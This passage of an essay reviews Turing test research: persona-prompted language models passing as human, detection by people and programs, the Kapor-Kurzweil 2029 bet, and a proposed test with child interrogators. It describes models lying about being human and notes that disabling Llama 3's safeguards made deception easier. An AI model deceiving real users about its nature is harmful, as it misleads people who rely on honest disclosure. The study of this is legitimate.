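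When Zhang and colleagues instead let judges ask the questions, in a live three-party version on a mobile phone app, the judges told GPT-3.5 from a person every time. Interrogators in the 2024 experiment, however, had taken GPT-3.5 for a human in half of its games. The live judges had a real person to compare it with, which probably made a large difference. The prompts also differed, since Zhang and colleagues gave the model a life story and the 2024 researchers gave it a slangy, careless manner. GPT-3.5 also sometimes gave itself away by refusing a question on the ground that it was an AI program.

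Zhang and colleagues tested that last explanation by switching to Llama 3 with its safeguards turned off. In 188 further trials, the 28 judges no longer had a perfect record, though they detected the machine more often as the conversation went on. Part of what had exposed GPT-3.5 was therefore its training to be safe and honest about what it was, not an inability to converse.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple statistical program to label single sentences as human or machine, without seeing the rest of the conversation. It recognized human sentences about as well as the human judges recognized human speakers, and it caught 67% of the machine sentences. It most easily caught BlenderBot, the machine that had fooled the human judges most often, so the text contained signs of its origin that people missed. But the program had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, and it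 did slightly worse than people on a machine it hadn't trained on.

People may be able to learn some of these signs, but the evidence is mixed. Judges who practiced briefly, finding out after each answer whether they were right, improved only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance. A group of 33 AI experts recognized machine responses more often than other judges did, but they were no better at recognizing people.

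## Do longer and harder conversations expose the machine?

Jones and Bergen's interrogators typically sent each witness about four messages in a five-minute game, which left little room to follow up a suspicious answer. To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with fifteen-minute games that interrogators could not end early.

The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. A typical conversation had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the interrogator. The table compares the results with those from the online participants' five-minute games. Its last column gives a plausible range for the true win rate, calculated from the numbers of wins.

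| Machine | Win rate, five minutes | Win rate, fifteen minutes | Wins, fifteen minutes | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model with persona | 76% (GPT-4.5) | 59% (GPT-5) | 89 of 150 | 51% to 67% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 56% | 84 of 151 | 48% to 63% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% | 16 of 95 | 11% to 26% |

Interrogators still couldn't pick out the person when the machine was GPT-5 or Llama. It is less certain that GPT-5 seemed more human than the people did. The difference between its score and 50% is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and the range in the table is slightly too narrow because it treats the games as independent, although many interrogators played more than one.

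All three scores fell, but the drop from 76% to 59% is weak evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too. Llama and ELIZA stayed the same, so their drops of 9 and 11 points are better evidence. Either drop could easily be chance, but it is less likely that both were. The extra ten minutes probably helped interrogators a little, unless the people recruited for the later study were warier of AI.

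Other evidence about length is mixed. Within the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Li and colleagues found that the length of a recorded conversation alone made no significant difference to whether listeners took a speech system for a person. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports the same for online group discussions, although the researchers had expected length to make detection easier. The listeners and readers in these two studies got more material from a longer conversation but couldn't ask questions. Judges in Zhang and colleagues' live test could, and they got better at detecting Llama 3 as the conversation went on.

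### A test that GPT-4 Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, their 2025 attempt to follow Turing's instructions closely. They ran a three-party game with GPT-4 Turbo as the machine and no short time limit. All but one of the participants correctly identified the machine.

The age of the model probably explains part of this. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators recognized its close relative GPT-4o in 79% of five-minute games. But GPT-4o had the plain prompt in those games. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. The two-party format is easier for the machine, so the prompt doesn't fully explain that score. Still, removing the persona halved GPT-4.5's win rate within a single experiment, so an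 older model with a less effective prompt could do very badly even in a short conversation.

The Finnish experiment also suggests that time was not the main cause, because its judges did no better than chance in games of at least half an hour. But it had too few verdicts and questions to rule out an effect of time.

The participants may also have mattered. Segersven and Henttonen argue that the result of a Turing test depends on the model's grasp of the subject, the prompt, the expertise the human participants share, and how realistic their ideas about AI are. People who share a lot of knowledge can test each other on it, and people who know what current models can do won't mistake slang for proof that they are talking to a human.

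Temtsin's result is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't pass an unhurried test in 2025, but weak evidence about newer models. Giving a current model a good persona and testing it under Temtsin's conditions, with the same kind of participants, would settle the disagreement.

### Who makes a good judge?

In 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reported that players who knew more about language models were more accurate at telling humans from machines, as were those who had played more games. But it was a public online game, and people who were good at it may have been more likely to keep playing.

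By 2026 the advantage of knowledge had disappeared. In the fifteen-minute games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy, and neither did age or education. Perhaps knowing a chatbot's usual habits helps less when a persona prompt suppresses them. But the participants were ordinary people describing their own knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers, and letting them practice with feedback.

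*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked them which conversation in each pair was with a person. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%.

Most of that advantage came from judging machines without a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 93% and 58%, and for the human interrogators 69% and 40%. The persona made the AI judges less accurate too, but only the human interrogators fell below chance.

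The persona had little effect on GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, which was right 89% of the time. Such programs estimate how predictable a text is to a language model, and treat high predictability as a sign that a model wrote it. A persona can make the witness sound bored or ignorant without making its wording unpredictable. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which isn't a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA as a machine every time. Hager and colleagues also note that the best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen similar output in training.

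When people can't tell a machine's answers from a person's, either there is no difference to find or they are missing it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities with more than 3,800 human judges. Each judge read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two written answers about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to say which was which.

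A simple statistical program could tell machine answers from human ones using features such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. People did better than chance with both models but found GPT-5 harder to spot. GPT-5 was much better than people when it acted as the judge, and it correctly treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine and typing errors as signs of a person.

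So GPT-5's answers differed from people's, and the human judges missed much of the difference. These were single answers, and GPT-5 was not trying to pass for anyone in particular. A model playing a persona in a conversation could show fewer signs of being a machine, but the GPTZero result suggests that it still shows many.

### Conversations in a group

In a group conversation, the machine also has to decide when to speak. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone then had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans were in the room.

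People were right 72% of the time and the AI agents 47%. An answer counted as right only if it named every human and no machine, so guessing would have scored 12.5%. Still, half of the participants that people named as human were machines, and the AI agents made this mistake more often.

The machines wrote too much. People wrote about five words per message, and the machines wrote more than three times as many. Each machine also sent about 3.5 times as many messages as a person did. People made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the machines, and the model that people found hardest to identify, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, misspelled the most words of any machine. Di Maio and colleagues used fairly small open models, and 13 of the 17 people worked in computing, so stronger models and a more ordinary group might produce a different result.

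Jones and Bergen's interface removed some of these clues. The machine had to keep its messages short and wait its turn, so it couldn't reveal itself by writing too much. A harder test would let the witness decide when to write and how much.

### The bet for 2029

The hardest test that anyone has agreed to run will settle a bet between Kapor and Kurzweil. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will arrange the test.

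Under the rules Kurzweil published, a committee of the two bettors, or their representatives, and a neutral member chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life histories. The judges can't use a program such as GPTZero, because the rules exclude anyone with computer-enhanced intelligence.

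After the interviews, each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must then meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 call the computer human and judge 3 calls it a machine. That meets the first condition, so the result depends on the ranks. Here are two possible sets of ranks, in order from judge 1 to judge 3.

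| Candidate | Ranks in a pass | Median | Ranks in a failure | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Foil B | 2, 1, 4 | 2 | 4, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Foil C | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the computer's median of 3 beats foils B and C, so it passes. In the second, it beats only foil C, so it fails, although it fooled the same judges.

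Even a machine that nobody can tell from a person could fail. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators judged real people to be human about two thirds of the time. If the judges of the bet do the same, such a machine has a 74% chance of convincing at least two of the three. Its chance of meeting the second condition is only somewhat better than even, because its ranks would depend on luck. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but set no number that the computer has to win. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029 if he pays for them.

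A two-hour interview is a much harder test than a fifteen-minute game. If one question in a hundred gives the machine away for certain, only about 10% of interrogators would catch it in a fifteen-minute game with 11 questions, and 150 games are too few to reveal such a small effect. At the same pace, a two-hour interview has 88 questions, and 59% of judges would catch it. The machine would then have only a 37% chance of fooling at least two of the three judges. GPT-5's 59% win rate is therefore compatible with losing the bet, even before allowing for judges who ask better questions than people on Prolific.

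The bet remained open in 2026. Kurzweil did not concede or claim victory when Eugene Goostman made the news. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that a machine had passed. Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet, because only the test that the Long Now Foundation arranges will count.

Forecasters have mostly favored Kurzweil. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether a machine would pass in time. On 30 October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 people was 85%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less sure. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a similar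 market at 52% on 24 November 2025.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers hard tests in general. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline. All of these forecasts were made before Jones and Bergen published the fifteen-minute games.

### Failing by knowing too much

A machine can also fail by being too capable, since witnesses' ignorance helped Jones and Bergen's interrogators recognize real people. A model that can explain tax law, translate Finnish and multiply large numbers has to hide most of these abilities to pass for one person, and must do so repeatedly in a two-hour interview. A judge could ask twenty unrelated factual questions and become suspicious if the witness gets them all right.

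A machine can also fail by being honest. Jones and Bergen note that a language model without any prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers often train models to do that. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and a model that refuses to lie can't win it, however well it converses.

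Turing granted in 1950 that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail the test, because what it does is very different from what a person does. He considered this a strong objection to the test, but thought it needn't worry anyone if a machine did manage to play the imitation game well.

A commenter on *update to samotsvety agi timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's predictions for general AI, says people might still find ways to tell an AI from a human long after AI has transformed the economy. The commenter adds that an AI could pass as human and have little economic effect, for instance because it costs too much or regulators hold it back.

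The meaning of a failure therefore depends on what gave the machine away. A machine that lost track of the conversation or contradicted its own life story lacked an ability that conversation requires. If it answered too well or declined to call itself human, the organizers could change the prompt or training and try again. The judges' stated reasons are a useful guide to what went wrong, since Zhao and colleagues found that people's explanations matched the clues they had actually used better than GPT-5's did. If the computer loses in 2029 because it knew too much, Kapor will win the bet, but the result will not support his argument that a machine needs human experience to talk like a person.

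## Can a machine fool a child?

A machine can probably fool a child, at least in typed conversation. Language models pass for people with many adults, and there is no sign that young children are better at recognizing them. But nobody seems to have tested this. Children have questioned machines in a few Turing tests, but most of those children were teenagers, and the programs were cruder than today's language models. The few children whose verdicts were published were never fooled.

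Forecasters who set the bar at fooling a child are hard to find. People who wanted an easier test than Turing's usually made the child the human witness, so that the machine only had to converse as well as a child does. In *Can we design a primary Turing test comparing with children?* (2013), a discussion on a chatbot forum, Hugh Loebner recalls suggesting this in the late 1980s, when a committee was drafting the rules of his contest. The committee quickly rejected the idea and limited the topics of conversation instead. Another forum member reports that the judges at the 2011 contest wanted witnesses aged two or three, with a parent to read out the questions and type the answers. Once a program could pass for a child of that age, the organisers would move on to four-year-olds, then five-year-olds, to find the oldest age it could match.

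That would measure the age of the oldest child a machine can imitate, not whether it can fool a child. Anyone who says that a machine couldn't fool even a child assumes that children are the easiest judges to deceive, which isn't obvious.

### Are children easy to fool?

Children know less than adults, so they should catch fewer of a machine's mistakes. They also readily treat things as if they were alive. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, questioned Scottish children aged 6 to 11 about smart speakers, which run voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Most overestimated the devices' intelligence and were unsure whether the devices had feelings. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that younger children are more likely than older ones to credit such devices with social and emotional qualities.

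Lack of knowledge may matter less than it seems. Few of the adults in Jones and Bergen's games asked about facts at all, and a language model gets most of a child's factual questions right anyway. Knowing too much can also look suspicious to a child. In a study by Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, an 11-year-old boy decided that one speaker was a machine "because he knows a lot". (The speaker was a man.)

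A child could also be a difficult judge. Young children talk more easily than they type, and in the tests by Li and Gao's team, adults recognized the machines by their voices. Children also change the subject without warning, which would confuse a program that works from keywords but should be much less of a problem for a language model. Pretend play may be harder for a language model. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which toys that run on language models had difficulty taking turns, responding to emotions and joining in young children's pretend play.

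A child can also ask about things adults know little about, such as who is friends with whom at school or this week's rules for a playground game. But the machine can invent a school, and the child can't check. Such questions help identify the machine only if the human witness gives noticeably better answers.

The machine must also speak at a level the child can follow. In *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation*, Rudenko, Norman and colleagues (2026) told two small language models to play a robot in a kindergarten and give short answers that a six-year-old could understand. A researcher playing the child typed 51 questions, such as "Can you walk?". The vocabulary was mostly suitable, since children usually learn 89% of the words before they are six. But the average reply contained 5.5 pieces of information, about twice what a preschool child can hold in mind, and 72.5%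 of the replies did not answer the question directly.

A four-year-old who asks a simple question and gets a long answer might suspect something, or might just lose interest. The result is weak evidence about the best models, though. One of the two models was a version of Llama 3.1 about a fiftieth of the size of the version that did well with adults, and both were playing a robot, a role that didn't require them to sound like a person.

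### Schoolchildren against scripted programs

School pupils first took part in a Turing test in 2008, as both judges and human witnesses, according to *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Shah, 2016). The clearest result comes from the 2011 Junior Loebner Prize. *Loebner Prize 2011* (Loebner, 2010) announced that secondary school pupils would be the judges. Ed Keedwell, who organised the 2011 contest at Exeter, had proposed a Turing test based on child development, and the junior prize grew out of that proposal.

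According to University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), the judges had to be between 12 and 14 years old, and the four who took part came from Torquay Boys' Grammar School. They used the three-party format of the main contest and had ten minutes with each of the four finalists, less than the adult judges had.

The pupils identified the machine every time. With four judges and four programs, there were 16 games, and the chance of getting all 16 right by guessing is 1 in 65,536. Still, 16 games can't show that the programs never fool anyone of that age. Programs that fooled pupils in 17% of games would have about a 5% chance of failing in all 16. The adult judges in the main contest weren't fooled either, so the contest gives no reason to think either group was easier to fool.

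The two groups did disagree about which programs seemed most human. Each judge ranked the programs, with 1 as the best.

| Program | Mean rank, adult judges | Mean rank, pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| ChipVivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

Rosette came first with the adults and last with the pupils, while Tutor rose from last place to joint first. *Pandorabots Rock the 2011 Loebner Competition!* (2011) attributes the difference to the judges' questions. Adult judges typically set something like an IQ test, asking, for example, how many syllables are in "banana", while the pupils typed "LOL" and "Wassup?" and asked what the witness had eaten for breakfast. This account comes from the makers of Zoe and Tutor, who had an interest in praising the pupils' approach, and four judges are too few to establish a difference in taste. It is still plausible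 because Rosette had also come first in the selection round, which used set questions such as whether an ant is larger than an anteater.

If the account is right, casual chat suited Zoe and Tutor better than puzzles did. The pupils chatted, but they still picked out the machine. Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a 13-year-old, also entered in 2011 but came eighth of nine in the selection vote, so it never faced these judges, who were about the age it claimed to be.

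The 2013 contest also had a junior section, in which teenagers were both the judges and the human witnesses. That is a better design, because a pupil can't find the human just by noticing which witness sounds like an adult. *Congratulations to Steve Worswick* (2013) reports that Mitsuku and Tutor tied for first place, and Izar and Rose for second. It gives only this ranking, so it isn't clear whether any pupil mistook a program for a person.

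Teenagers also judged at Bletchley Park in June 2012, in a large Turing test organised by the University of Reading. *25 Days to 100th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth!* (2012) advertised five places for judges aged 10 to 17, with a small computer as a prize for the best judge. University of Reading's *Teenager finds computer test easy PC!* (2012) names the winner as 15-year-old Chris Chapman, who correctly judged which witnesses were machines. Chapman asked the witnesses how they were feeling and whether they had had a good weekend, and mentioned floods that were in the news. But as the best of a handful of judges, Chapman was probably lucky as well as good, so this record isn't representative of the group.

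*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2014) gives results for the whole event. Judges took the machine for a human in 8 of 60 three-party games. In 30 two-party games, they did so 5 times and were unsure twice. These figures combine teenagers and adults. *Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (Warwick, Shah and Moor, 2013) also mentions child judges at the event but focuses on six conversations with surprising outcomes. Teenagers were again among the judges and human witnesses at the 2014 event where Goostman became famous, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, so a few of the people it fooled may have been young.

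Shah and Henry had tested younger children in about 2005, though the children only read conversations. They gave 46 children aged 8 to 12 and 53 adults one transcript each from the 2003 Loebner contest. They had deliberately chosen four conversations that misled the original judges. In one, a judge rated a program called Jabberwock as probably human, and in the other three, judges rated a person as probably or definitely a machine.

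All 12 children who read the Jabberwock conversation recognized the machine, compared with 9 of 12 adults. This difference may be due to chance. If any three of the 24 readers had missed the machine at random, there would be an 11% chance that all three were adults. The children also often mistook humans for machines. Of the 34 who read one of the other conversations, 16 decided that the human witness was a machine. Adults did the same in 17 of 41 cases. In one conversation, 11 of the 12 children took the judge for a machine as well.

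All this evidence comes from programs whose mistakes often revealed that they were machines. It shows that children aged about eight and over can notice when an answer doesn't fit the question. Language models seldom make that mistake, so children will need other clues to identify them.

### Sorting texts and pictures

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well children recognize the output of newer systems. In a task that involved no conversation, 37 children aged 6 to 10 and 49 adults aged 18 to 34 sorted texts and pictures by whether a person or an AI had made them.

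The children first heard a story about Ms. Shelby, a teacher, and the "SmartBot", an AI. They saw a short text about space and a photograph of a golden retriever from Ms. Shelby, then watched an experimenter type requests that made the SmartBot produce similar ones. After four practice rounds, they said whether each of 128 items came from Ms. Shelby or the SmartBot. The items were 32 short texts, 32 pictures of objects, 32 artworks and 32 faces. Half of each category came from AI, and the children knew that half of the total did.

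The human texts were passages of 30 to 35 words from children's non-fiction books, on subjects such as animals, transport and the seasons. The researchers asked ChatGPT for passages of the same length on similar subjects. Because some of the children couldn't read well, the same computer voice read all the texts aloud.

The children were right 49% of the time and the adults 59%, or about 63 and 76 items out of 128. The gap is much too large to be chance. By category, the children's scores were:

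| Items | Children's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Objects | 54% |
| Art | 51% |
| Texts | 47% |
| Faces | 43% |

Guessing gives 50%, so a score reliably below that means something misled the children. They tended to credit Ms. Shelby with too many items, especially the faces. The evidence that they did worse than guessing on the texts is thin. Langer and colleagues saw that the scores were low and then tested only for scores below chance. The ordinary test, which allows for a difference in either direction, falls just short of significance. It is safer to conclude that the children couldn't tell the texts apart.

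Older children did no better than younger ones, and neither vocabulary nor skill at abstract puzzles made a significant difference, but technology use did. Parents reported how often their child had used each of a list of devices in the past week, from televisions and tablets to voice assistants, and children who used them more tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.52, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship, so differences in technology use could account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Because the study included only 37 children, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to −0.73.

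Langer and colleagues suggest that heavy users may see so much AI material that it looks normal to them. Alternatively, these children may be used to the more polished work of recent AI systems, and so mistake the flaws of the older systems in the study for signs of a human. If so, the relationship might disappear or reverse with newer material. Both explanations are uncertain, because families whose children use many devices may differ from other families in unmeasured ways. The survey was also imperfect, since every parent said that their child had never used generative AI, yet many children mentioned "AI" when explaining their choices, although the experimenters had called it only the SmartBot.

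The families were mostly white and well off, and the materials came from systems that were already old by 2026. The bigger limitation for a Turing test is that a child who hears 30 words about the moon can't ask a question, whereas in a conversation the child could ask the witness to explain something or play along with a joke. Such a short passage also contains almost nothing about its writer, and professional editing may make human texts more uniform. But a machine in a conversation can invent a name, a family and a favourite food, while ChatGPT wasn't pretending to be anyone when it wrote about the moon. The 49% therefore can't be used to estimate how often children would be right in a Turing test.

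### What children ask machines

Children test machines when they get the chance. Xiao and colleagues worked with 76 children aged 7 to 9 in five American schools. Each child brought a toy from home and used ToyTalk to create an AI version of it, choosing its job, personality and rules of behaviour. The children then talked to their AI toys by typing or speaking. They most often asked about the toy's identity and knowledge, but they also tested its abilities, its memory and how it described its relationships. When an answer didn't match the character they had in mind, they usually corrected the toy, kept asking and tested it again.

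Questions about identity and memory could be useful in a Turing test, as could retesting, because a machine has to keep an invented life consistent. But the children knew they were talking to a machine and wanted to find out whether it was the right character. A child in a Turing test would have to look for signs that the character was not a real person.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) observed 63 pupils using a chatbot that answered questions about space, dinosaurs and shoes. Some pupils tested it with questions they could already answer, such as how big a *T. rex* was, and trusted it when it answered correctly. This is a sensible way to check whether a source is reliable, but a poor way to recognize a machine, since a person may know the answer too. Most pupils asked no more than three questions, though one first-grader, aged about seven, asked 21.

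### Believing that a machine has feelings

A child who believes that Alexa has feelings hasn't mistaken it for a person. The child can see the speaker on the shelf and may think of it as something like a pet or a character in a story. But a child who is sure that machines feel nothing may still mistake a machine's typed message for one from another child.

Children can believe that a machine thinks without believing that it is alive. Of the 37 children Langer and colleagues questioned, 35 said that the SmartBot wasn't alive, but 18 said that it could think for itself and 8 said that it had feelings. Children who attributed more human qualities to it were somewhat less accurate at sorting, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

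The comparison between the SmartBot and Ms. Shelby is harder to interpret. The children gave the two similar scores for agency, which included making decisions and thinking for oneself (43% of the possible "yes" answers for the SmartBot and 46% for Ms. Shelby). For experience, which covered being alive, having feelings, taking offence and having friends, the scores were 26% and 54%. But a real teacher is alive and has feelings, so Ms. Shelby's 54% is strangely low. Perhaps some of the children thought of her as a character in a story. The similar agency scores are therefore weak evidence that children think an AI has a mind like a person's.

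Studies that Andries and Robertson review found that children think voice assistants are intelligent and can make friends, but know that the devices aren't alive and can't breathe. Some researchers think that children are forming a new category between living things and objects. An experimenter should therefore ask the child which witness is a real person, because "Is it alive?" and "Does it have feelings?" would both give misleading results.

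### A test that would settle it

Nobody appears to have published a controlled three-party test with young children as the interrogators. The Junior Loebner Prize came closest, but it had only four judges, all aged 12 or older. Langer and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no published work had directly examined whether children can tell human-made material from AI material. They overlooked Shah and Henry's study of transcripts, but very little had been published.

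A suitable test could use interrogators aged 7 to 9. The human witness should be a child of the same age from a different school, so that the two don't know each other. If the human witness were an adult, the interrogator might only be judging which witness was better at talking to children. The machine should have a persona prompt for a child of that age.

Young children would have trouble typing, since Vahedian Movahed and Martin found that first-graders often needed help with it. If the test used natural speech, the children might recognize the machine by its voice alone. A compromise is to let the children speak while adults type exactly what they say. One computer voice then reads out both witnesses' replies, as a computer voice did with the texts in Langer's study. The software should limit both witnesses to short replies and make the interrogator wait equally long for each. A later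 version could use natural voices to measure how much difference they make.

A game would go as follows:

1. The interrogator practises with a witness that is plainly a machine and one that is plainly a person, and shows that they understand the question.
2. The interrogator talks to one witness for five minutes and then to the other, in random order.
3. The interrogator may ask both witnesses one more question.
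4. The interrogator says which witness is the real child, how sure they are, and why.
5. The experimenter asks separately whether each witness has feelings.

Talking to one witness at a time makes the game easier to follow. Even adults have trouble dividing their attention. In one three-party game that Shah and colleagues describe, the judge sent seven messages to the machine and three to the person, then decided that both were human. Some of the children should question ELIZA instead of the language model. If they can't tell that ELIZA is a machine either, they may not be paying attention or may not understand the task.

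Parents should give written consent for both the interrogator and the child witness, and the children should also agree and be free to stop at any time. The experimenter can tell them beforehand that one witness is a computer that will pretend to be a child. Interrogators in a three-party test know this anyway, so telling them doesn't spoil the test, and it makes the deception part of a game the child has agreed to play. An adult should read the machine's replies before the child hears them, block any that are harmful, and keep a record of those blocked. The children should use invented names. Andries and Robertson found that children understand little about what happens to their data, so they can't be expected to protect it themselves.

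Straight after the verdict, the experimenter should tell the interrogator which witness was the machine, introduce the two children to each other by video, and let the interrogator question the machine again without its persona, so that it says it is a computer. Children who guessed wrong should be told that adults often do too. Each child plays only once, so knowing the answer can't affect their later games, but they may tell their friends, so it would be best to test all the participants from one class on the same day.

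### How many games?

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine can pass more easily in a small experiment. A stricter rule for children would require evidence that the children are right less than 60% of the time, and a machine would then be more likely to fail a small experiment than to pass it.

Suppose the children are right in exactly half of *n* independent games. The usual approximation for the highest true accuracy that fits this result, with 95% confidence on one side, is

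0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one experiment to the next, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 5% chance of error on one side. For the limit to be below 0.6, √*n* must be greater than 1.645 × 0.5 / 0.1, or 8.225. Squaring this gives 67.7, so the experiment needs 68 games. With 16 games, as in the Junior Loebner Prize, the limit would be 71%. About 17 games would be enough to bring the limit down to 70%, the accuracy in Turing's forecast.

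With 68 games, the machine passes only if the children are right in no more than 34. Children who are guessing will be right more often than that nearly half the time, so even a machine that nobody could recognize would have only about a 55% chance of passing. About 155 games would raise that chance to roughly 80%. A machine that seems more human than the child witness would need fewer games. If children were right in only 41% of games, as adults were in fifteen-minute games with GPT-5, 68 games would put the limit at 51%.

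The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, so each interrogator and each child witness should take part only once. If each interrogator played four games, and results from the same interrogator had a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need 68 × (1 + 3 × 0.1) games, or about 89, to be equally precise.

Finding out whether children are easier to fool than adults would take a much larger study, with both groups facing the same machine under the same conditions. If children were right 50% of the time and adults 60%, roughly the gap that Langer and colleagues found in sorting, the study would need nearly 400 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

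## Does passing for a person show strong AI?

Even if a language model passed every proposed conversational test, including the two-hour interviews of the Kapor and Kurzweil bet and a careful game with seven-year-olds, that wouldn't establish that it has a mind, which is what Searle means by strong AI. The term more commonly means general human-level ability. Passing the tests would be some evidence of that, but researchers can now measure ability much more directly by giving machines difficult work.

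### The man in the Chinese room

Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He can't read Chinese and knows the characters only as shapes. People outside push in sheets of Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the characters the rules specify, and pushes them back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

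In this story Searle does what a computer does when it runs a program. He argued that if he can carry out the whole program without understanding Chinese, then a computer can't understand Chinese just by running it. By this argument, even a perfect score on a Turing test in Chinese wouldn't show understanding, because the room would get a perfect score too.

In the "systems reply", critics argued that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle responded that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the questions meant.

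His response is less decisive than it looks. The man who has memorized the rules will express opinions in Chinese about food and politics that aren't his own and that he couldn't report in English. Perhaps he is performing an empty trick, or there are now two sets of beliefs in one head. We should expect the English speaker to be unaware of the Chinese opinions in both cases, so his ignorance doesn't tell us which description is right.

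Mark Halpern criticizes the systems reply from another direction in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006). Supporters of the reply point out that no single part of a brain thinks, although the whole brain does. Halpern answers that we already know brains think, whereas nobody knows whether any thinking goes on in the room. That is a good objection to anyone who claims that the room understands, but Searle's critics don't need to claim that. Searle said he had shown that a program alone can't produce understanding, and his critics only have to point out that one part's failure to understand doesn't prove this.

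### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does even less than the man in the room. Its makers and the machine would proceed like this:

1. The makers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour.
2. They keep only those in which the machine's side makes sense.
3. When the interrogator sends a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line.
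4. After each further message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and again sends the next line.

This machine would talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but its makers would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what the answers are. Halpern gives a more everyday example, in which a man who knows no mathematics owns the only existing table of sines. He could make a good living selling instant answers, and his customers would think he was a brilliant mathematician.

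The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the interrogator sends four messages of 20 words each, with ten sensible choices for each word. That makes 10^20 possible messages and 10^80 possible sequences of four, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. The machine needs a stored reply for every sequence. With 11 messages, about as many as interrogators sent in the fifteen-minute games, it would need 10^220 replies.

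Block can accept all this, because he needed only a machine that is possible in principle. But a real machine like Llama 3.1 has only 405 billion weights, so it can't contain anything like such a table and must have some more general way of producing sensible replies to new messages. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test along these lines in 2007. This defense doesn't work against Searle, because Searle's rulebook could be a compact set of rules for working out a reply.

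Halpern thinks that a machine's apparent intelligence is always the "pickled or flash-frozen product" of somebody's earlier thinking. That describes a table of sines well, but it is less accurate for a program that calculates the sine of an angle nobody has ever looked up. Halpern would credit the programmers and every mathematician before them, back to the Babylonians. But living mathematicians rely on that earlier work just as much, and nobody concludes that they don't think.

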